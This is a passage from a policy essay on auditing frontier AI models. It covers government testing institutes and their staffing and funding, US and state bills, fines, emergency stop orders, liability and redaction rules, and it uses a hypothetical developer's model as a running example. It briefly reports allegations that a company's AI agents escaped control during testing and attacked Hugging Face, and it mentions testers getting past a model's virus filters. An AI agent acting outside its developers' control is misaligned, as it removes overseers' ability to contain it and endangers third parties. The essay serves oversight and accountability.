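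But publication in Britain also depended on a politician's choice. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI, and the letter helps his case. A prime minister who had promised voters that AI was under control might have withheld it. A statutory duty to publish would protect the institute under either kind of leader.

### Access, and somewhere safe to use it

AISI has achieved a lot without legal power. Transformer found that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from the American center. Neither body can compel a company, so the difference probably reflects money, staff and trust. Secrecy could also explain part of it, since companies may not list findings that American officials want to keep quiet.

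If access is voluntary, a company with something to hide can refuse it. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* records that the British government once promised to put its AI Security Institute (AISI) on a statutory footing. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

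A useful access law would cover models that companies use only internally and versions with the safeguards removed. It would also let the institute question staff and would punish refusal. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for denying access.

The institute needs rooms and computers where staff with clearances can run classified tests. It should avoid keeping copies of the weights, because a building that held six companies' models would be very attractive to thieves. Testing on the developer's own servers would remove the need for copies, but the developer might read the secret test questions in its logs. The two sides would need a sealed environment that neither controls alone.

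Using existing facilities would be faster than building new ones. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centers already have secure sites and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Their funding comes from the Defense Department, however, which wants to use the models.

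### How many people it would take

If six developers each make four major releases a year and each release takes 60 person-weeks to test, the institute has 24 releases to test, which takes 1,440 person-weeks. With each employee working 46 weeks a year, it needs about 31 full-time testers.

Thirty-one testers would be enough only if releases were evenly spread. Finishing 60 person-weeks of work on a model in 30 days takes about 14 people, so 31 testers can handle two models at once. If releases fall at random, three or more reviews would overlap a little under a third of the time, and four or more about one day in seven. During those overlaps, the institute would have to shorten its tests or let some models through untested.

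The figure of 31 also covers only testing new releases. The table adds the rest, using rough assumptions that readers can change.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new releases | 24 at 60 person-weeks | 31 |
| Building and replacing tests | One person for every two testers | 16 |
| Retesting modified models and studying incidents | 24 at 15 person-weeks | 8 |
| Testing foreign open-weight models | 6 at 30 person-weeks | 4 |
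| Checking private auditors' reports | 18 at 8 person-weeks | 3 |
| Managers, lawyers, security and support | One for every three people above | 21 |
| **Total** | | **83** |

Employing 83 people at $350,000 each, including benefits and secure office space, would cost about $29 million a year. METR's analysis of the OpenAI agents used about $400,000 of computing credits. Spending the same amount on each of 24 releases would add $9.6 million, bringing the total to about $39 million.

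The American center's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people but no computing. A budget of $20 million would cover the computing and 30 people, which is only about enough to test the releases.

The estimate depends most on the number of releases. If all six developers matched Anthropic's 2026 pace, testing alone would take about 110 people for their 84 launches a year. An institute could reduce this number by testing small updates lightly, provided the institute rather than the developer decided which updates were small.

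### Pay, and people who move between the two sides

The $350,000 assumption may be too low for the best testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more at companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the 62 technical staff cost twice as much, the yearly total would rise to about $60 million.

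Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty". This would give the institute current knowledge, but a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A ban on hiring from developers would go too far, since it would have excluded Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before becoming the center's head of AI safety. A narrower rule would bar recruits from testing a former employer's models for two years. With six developers of equal size, the institute would lose a sixth of each recruit's testing time. The institute could also require departing staff to observe the waiting period suggested for private auditors, though some candidates would then refuse the job.

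### Who pays

Annual appropriations expose the institute to every budget dispute. The American center's funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop, while the models it tests became far more capable.

Companies could easily pay instead. Split equally among six developers, $39 million is $6.5 million each, which is about 0.14% of the roughly $4.7 billion Dunmore spends on AI each year. But how the government collects the money affects the institute's independence. If companies paid for each test they requested, the institute would have a reason to please them. The US Food and Drug Administration gets about two-thirds of its funding for reviewing human drugs from fees, and it negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Critics say this arrangement puts too much weight on speed.

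The American accounting board has a better arrangement. It charges listed companies according to their market value, and the audit firms it inspects don't decide how much it gets. An AI levy could work similarly. Congress would set the rate as a share of AI spending, and the money would go to the institute automatically. The FRONTIER Act's register fee would raise too little.

Donated computing can also make an institute dependent on AI companies, though less obviously. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That may be reasonable for a laboratory that studies disease, but an institute that tests those companies' models should buy its own credits, because a donor could stop giving after a harsh report.

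### What H.R. 9363 would fix

Rep. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the American center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. His reason, quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, is that it is "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

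The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

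The bill does little about the other needs:

- **Access.** Companies would enter into voluntary agreements for testing. The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power.
- **Staff.** The Secretary of Commerce could pay up to 15 people as much as the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. The cap covers appointments "under this subsection", which also mentions ordinary employees, so a strict reader could apply it to them too.
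- **Leadership.** The Secretary would appoint a director within three months. The bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, and the whole section would expire after five years.
- **Publishing.** The director "may" publish evaluations. Information that a company provides could not become public without its consent.

The last restriction could let a company suppress test results. If Dunmore gave the center D5 and testers found a way past its virus filters, Dunmore might argue that the result was based on information it had provided and refuse to let the center release it. The bill also repeats the June draft's ban on using such information to regulate the company, which could keep the finding from the officials who supervise audits. Congress could fix both problems by stating that test results belong to the center.

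The director would gain some standing inside government, including the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would make it harder for officials to ignore a finding, but it would not stop the White House from hiding one.

Protecting the director from political dismissal is harder. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a president to remove the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause. Congress could instead require the Secretary to send it written reasons 30 days before dismissing the director, similar to the notice it requires for inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, so a notice rule mostly makes a political firing easier to see.

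### An Under Secretary without an office

The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only through a definition. It authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire or pay experts. The June draft, which gave similar work to CAISI, would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

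The Under Secretary would have to issue all the Act's main regulations within 180 days and set up a confidential channel for incident reports. If finding and clearing a candidate takes three months and public comment takes two, one month is left to draft the regulations. The Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment alone, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Skipping confirmation would save time but remove the one public hearing at which senators could ask about the candidate's ties to the industry.

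This may be careless drafting that the sponsors will fix. Congress can fund an office without a separate authorization, and the department could lend it staff from the existing center, but that center has too few people for its own work. I would rather Congress pass the two bills together, put the funding and pay rules in the FRONTIER Act itself, and delay the audit duties until the office has written its rules.

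### How a failing institute looks from outside

When no reports appear, outsiders can't tell whether there was nothing to report or reports were suppressed. Routine publication helps, as a different part of the Commerce Department shows. Former officials told CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department* that they could no longer add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names. Anyone could check for a gap in additions, because the government publishes each one. The last came on October 9, 2025, and the list had not gone a year without one since 2008.

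An institute should also publish a list of the models it has tested, with dates and versions, even when the results are secret. Its test reports could be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The five Senate Democrats who complained of opaque oversight in August asked the administration to reply in that form, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

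| Weakness | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|
| No power to demand access | The institute tests only willing companies, or tests models after release |
| No secure facilities | Its reports leave out weapons and advanced hacking |
| Too few staff | Launches outnumber tests, and the same tests recur after developers have had time to train for them |
| Unstable or compromised funding | The budget stays flat as launches multiply, or the accounts show loans and company credits |
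| Unprotected leadership | Acting directors stay for months, or a director leaves soon after a disputed finding |
| Pressure to soften findings | The summary is milder than the test data, or reports stop |
| Pressure to harden findings | Officials drop the testers' caveats, or act against one company while ignoring the same flaw in its rivals |

The American center already shows several of these signs, but document requests have not settled whether political pressure is the cause. In November, the administration declined to release key papers on its voluntary testing framework despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

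Pressure to overstate findings is easier to miss, because an alarming report looks independent. AISI's directors wrote that AI could outpace human oversight, but that they "remain highly uncertain", and Burnham repeated the caveat to Parliament. Anyone worried about exaggeration can check whether later speeches include such caveats.

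## What follows from a pass or a fail

An audit changes a company's behavior only if the result can help or hurt the company. A government can have the result published, or it can also require fixes, fine the company, withdraw a certificate or stop the model. Publication costs little and works when customers, insurers or investors care about the findings. Withdrawing a certificate hurts only a company that needs one, for instance to win government contracts or defend against a lawsuit.

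The FRONTIER Act would use publication, fines and stop orders. But a developer that failed an adequacy assessment would mostly face paperwork.

### A failed assessment, day by day

Suppose Dunmore's IVO reports two material weaknesses in D5. Biologists can get past the virus filters in five hours, and staff ran hacking exercises without monitoring. The IVO recommends stricter filters and full monitoring.

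On day 14, the last day for a reply, Dunmore says it will monitor the exercises but keep its filters, because stricter ones would block too many paying customers. On day 21, the IVO signs an opinion that this is not enough. On day 30, Dunmore sends the Under Secretary that opinion and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. Dunmore has met every deadline in the U.S. House text, so it owes no fine.

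The bill's fines for very large developers cover missed deadlines, refused access and false statements to the Under Secretary, but not a bad finding. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when a fix becomes compulsory, but the list of finable duties does not include those rules, so they might be hard to enforce. The public might not learn that the IVO found Dunmore's fixes inadequate, because Dunmore must publish the IVO's original report but not its later opinion on the fixes.

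If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, Dunmore has seven days to reply, the IVO has seven more to judge the reply, and the Under Secretary must receive both within 21 days of the new report. The bill also doesn't require Dunmore to publish any of this, so the old favorable report could stay on its website until the next one replaced it, perhaps six months later.

Congress could require a developer to make the fixes its IVO calls necessary or show that another fix works equally well. It could also let the developer appeal to the Under Secretary, because otherwise a mistaken private assessor could force an expensive change.

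### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If Dunmore published its report 45 days late, it could owe $45 million. A company that just meets the top tier's revenue test has taken in $5 billion over 36 months, or about $1.7 billion a year, so $45 million would be about 2.7 percent of one year's revenue. Dunmore took in $5 billion last year, so the same fine would be a little over three days of its revenue.

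A company might pay the fine rather than comply. If weaker filters earned Dunmore an extra $3 million a day, it would make more money by paying the maximum fine every day than by keeping the stronger ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeys a court faces further penalties. That threat probably matters more to a rich developer than the fine.

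A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for failing an adequacy assessment. If Dunmore had kept its old limit of 50 people with access to the weights and given 71 people access for a year, it could owe up to $365 million. Fines that large would give companies even more reason to keep their frameworks vague than the Illinois penalties would.

The table shows the most Dunmore could pay for a 45-day breach of its framework, assuming the breach is its first violation in Illinois and also violates its EU duty to reduce systemic risk.

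| Regime | Maximum fine | Dunmore's maximum | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $45 million | US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | Illinois attorney general |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $150 million | European Commission |

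The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins, which also notes that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Fines for violating a framework do not accumulate daily, so a company with $500 million in revenue would risk 0.2 percent of one year's revenue on a first violation. The EU can also fine a company for ignoring an order to reduce a systemic risk, which would close the gap that Dunmore used on day 14.

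Under the federal bill, a state's lawsuit would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. This protects companies from paying twice, but a weak federal case could hold up a stronger state one.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also let Dunmore keep selling D5 as long as particular safeguards were running.

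If an IVO decided that a weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this covers any model that poses a material catastrophic risk today, even if the harm is years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress should define the word.

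The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Dunmore would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close. Suppose it receives an order on October 10:

- Dunmore has until October 20 to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by November 19. At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
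- The provisional order ends by November 24 at the latest.
- The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a full written finding. If that order comes on November 20, it lasts until February 18, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once Dunmore met its conditions or the danger had passed. Dunmore could apply for this at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

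Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could hear the case, and the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Dunmore could then appeal within 30 days.

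Keeping courts out for a few weeks makes sense, since a judge who lifted an order by mistake might not be able to undo the harm. But if the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, Dunmore could apparently never challenge it in court on ordinary grounds. If D5 brought in half of Dunmore's revenue, a 45-day stop would cost about $300 million. Congress could let courts review orders after they expire, which would discourage careless orders without weakening urgent ones.

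The public would see final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy of each within three days.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the section as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary's duty to share evidence would address Anthropic's complaint about the June order against Fable 5, which officials issued while showing the company almost none of their evidence. But officials who gave a different reason for an order, such as protecting a military secret, might not have to follow the section.

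A stop order also needs a reliable way to stop the model. Governor Newsom's September order asked for recommendations by November 16 on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Mondaq.

### Using an audit as a defense in court

A good audit can also help a company when someone sues it. The FRONTIER Act would give developers no such protection, and it would leave general state laws in place, so a victim could still sue Dunmore for negligence. While writing SB 813, California went back and forth for more than a year on whether audits should protect developers from lawsuits.

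| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | What an injured person would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Full defense if a state-approved private body had certified the model | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | Court presumes that the developer took due care | Evidence against that presumption |
| Enacted September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | An ordinary case, which the audit may help or hurt |

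The bill's sponsor, Fathom, and a group of academics supported the first version. They argued that private experts could keep standards current and that clear legal rules would encourage companies to meet them. Voluntary audits need some reward, because a company that gets nothing for a good result has little reason to risk a bad one. The case for a reward is much weaker if the law requires audits.

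The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) accepted the value of outside experts but strongly criticized rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits. In its example, a company keeps certified self-driving cars on the road after noticing serious safety problems, one of them kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, and noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself.

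Critics called this selling protection. For example, suppose Dunmore faces a 1 percent chance each year of a successful $3 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $30 million a year. A certificate that blocked the lawsuit would be worth six times the $5 million that Dunmore pays its audit firm, Marsh Lane. Dunmore could pay much more for an easy certificate and still save money, while people injured by D5 would bear the loss.

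The Consumer Attorneys of California told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The enacted law comes close to that position. According to the text on GovBuddy, an audit counts if someone "performed" it to a recognized standard, whether or not the company passed. Dunmore could therefore mention an audit it failed, but the person suing would be more likely to bring it up. If the audit report had warned about the virus filters and Dunmore did nothing, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness.

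BSA, a software trade group, objected in August that the law might lead people to expect companies to hire a state-approved verifier even when another check would suit the company better. A lawyer could create that expectation in court by asking a jury why a developer had never hired one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state had no audit report to rely on, so it used general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argues that the public should not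 have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

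The case shows how hard it is for a state to collect evidence after an incident. Bonta's office had already served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

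An auditor with access to the company's records would have known about many of these incidents before anyone sued. Her report could have helped either side, by showing that OpenAI ignored a warning or that its precautions were reasonable when it took them. Without an agreed standard, a judge must now decide what precautions were reasonable.

Lawsuits have advantages too. A general law can reach conduct that a company's framework never mentions, and California's unfair practices law has no compute threshold. The July bill's exception for general laws would probably still let a state bring this kind of case. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and officials may hesitate to sue a company that helps fund the state's budget. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the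 state's deficit into a surplus.

### What the company can black out

Redactions can weaken an audit, because a company's strongest reason to fix a fault may be that everyone can read about it. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact parts of an IVO's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is very broad. It would cover D5's virus filters, so Dunmore could try to hide that biologists got past them in five hours.

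Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals could copy the way the biologists split up their request if the public report described it. But Dunmore could black out the method and still publish the result, the time it took and the recommended fix.

If federal or participating state officials think a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. For example, if Dunmore published on day 30 and a state attorney general objected on day 40, the answer might come on day 70. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees that the redaction was excessive, though Dunmore could presumably face a fine if it refused to restore the passage.

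Journalists, researchers and the IVO have no right to ask for a review, and a freedom of information request would not produce the full report because the bill exempts it. Congress could let the IVO publish a short statement identifying any redaction it considers unjustified. This would take little extra work, since the IVO already knows what the redacted passages say.

Illinois officials may have even less information. The state's law gives the attorney general access to the audit report with the company's redactions, although another clause implies that officials may hold unredacted copies. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so that office should be able to read the whole report.

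Under the federal bill, Dunmore could be fined for misleading the Under Secretary in its post-assessment report, but the bill has no similar rule for the public summary. Dunmore could write there that its IVO "confirmed strong safeguards across most areas" and leave out the filters. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, a rule that should cover a summary of the compliance audit.

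### When a pass should expire

An auditor can show which version of a model a pass covers by recording a hash of the weights and another of the filters. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Customers could then check whether the pass still covers the product on sale.

The first version of SB 813 would have required each certifier to set an expiry date and say which updates needed a new certificate. The enacted law left this out. A workable rule would depend on what has changed:

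| What changes | What should expire |
|---|---|
| Dunmore trains the weights further | Findings about the model's abilities and behavior |
| Dunmore replaces the filters | Findings about misuse, until testers attack the new ones |
| D5 gets new tools, such as access to a bank's payment system | Findings about what the model can do on its own |
| Someone publishes a new way past the filters | Findings about misuse, even though D5 is the same |
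| Dunmore moves the weights to another data center | Findings about security |
| Nothing | Everything after six months, because attackers improve |

If Dunmore updates its filters every week, this rule would require constant retesting. Since 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration has had the power to approve a medical device manufacturer's plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. To avoid constant retesting, an auditor could similarly agree in advance that Dunmore may add new blocking rules, provided an automatic test shows that the filters still block everything they blocked before. Any change that removed a rule would need a new check.

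### Judging the regime after three years

A legislature could review the whole system after three years, but it should count those years from the first assessments. The first adequacy reports could take two and a half years to arrive, so a review three years after enactment might have only one or two per company to study.

The absence of a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the risk is low. If six developers went three years without one (18 company-years), the yearly chance for each could still be as high as 15 percent, by the same calculation used for filter tests. Officials would therefore need to count smaller, more common events.

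| Measure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults that auditors found before release, as a share of all those found within a year after it | The share rises | Nobody looks for faults after release |
| Recommended fixes that a second team confirmed within 90 days | Most of them | Auditors recommend only easy fixes |
| Serious failures in models that had passed, in areas the audit covered | Few, and falling | Companies fail to notice or report them |

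The share of faults that auditors find is more useful than the number. Suppose they find 30 serious faults before release in the first year, and outsiders find another 20 afterwards. In the third year, auditors again find 30, but outsiders find five. The auditors' share has risen from 60 to 86 percent.

Officials can also estimate how many faults everyone missed. Suppose the IVO finds 20 faults in D5, a government team working separately finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The government team found half of the IVO's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults. The total would then be:

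*N* ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults, which leaves about five that neither noticed. This estimate is too low if both teams search in the same places, which is likely if they use the same published methods.

The FRONTIER Act would require some of this information to be collected. The Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents, starting by January 1, 2028, and the Government Accountability Office would study the market for IVOs. The Secretary would also report on emergency orders every six months. None of these reports would have to include counts of faults, fixes or failures in models that had passed, though the Under Secretary would receive most of the documents needed to count them.

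Incident reports would begin well before the first adequacy assessments, which would give officials a baseline. They should expect more reports at first, because auditors will notice incidents that companies used to miss. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to publish its own figures for the three measures each year, so that the office running the system would not be the only one evaluating it.
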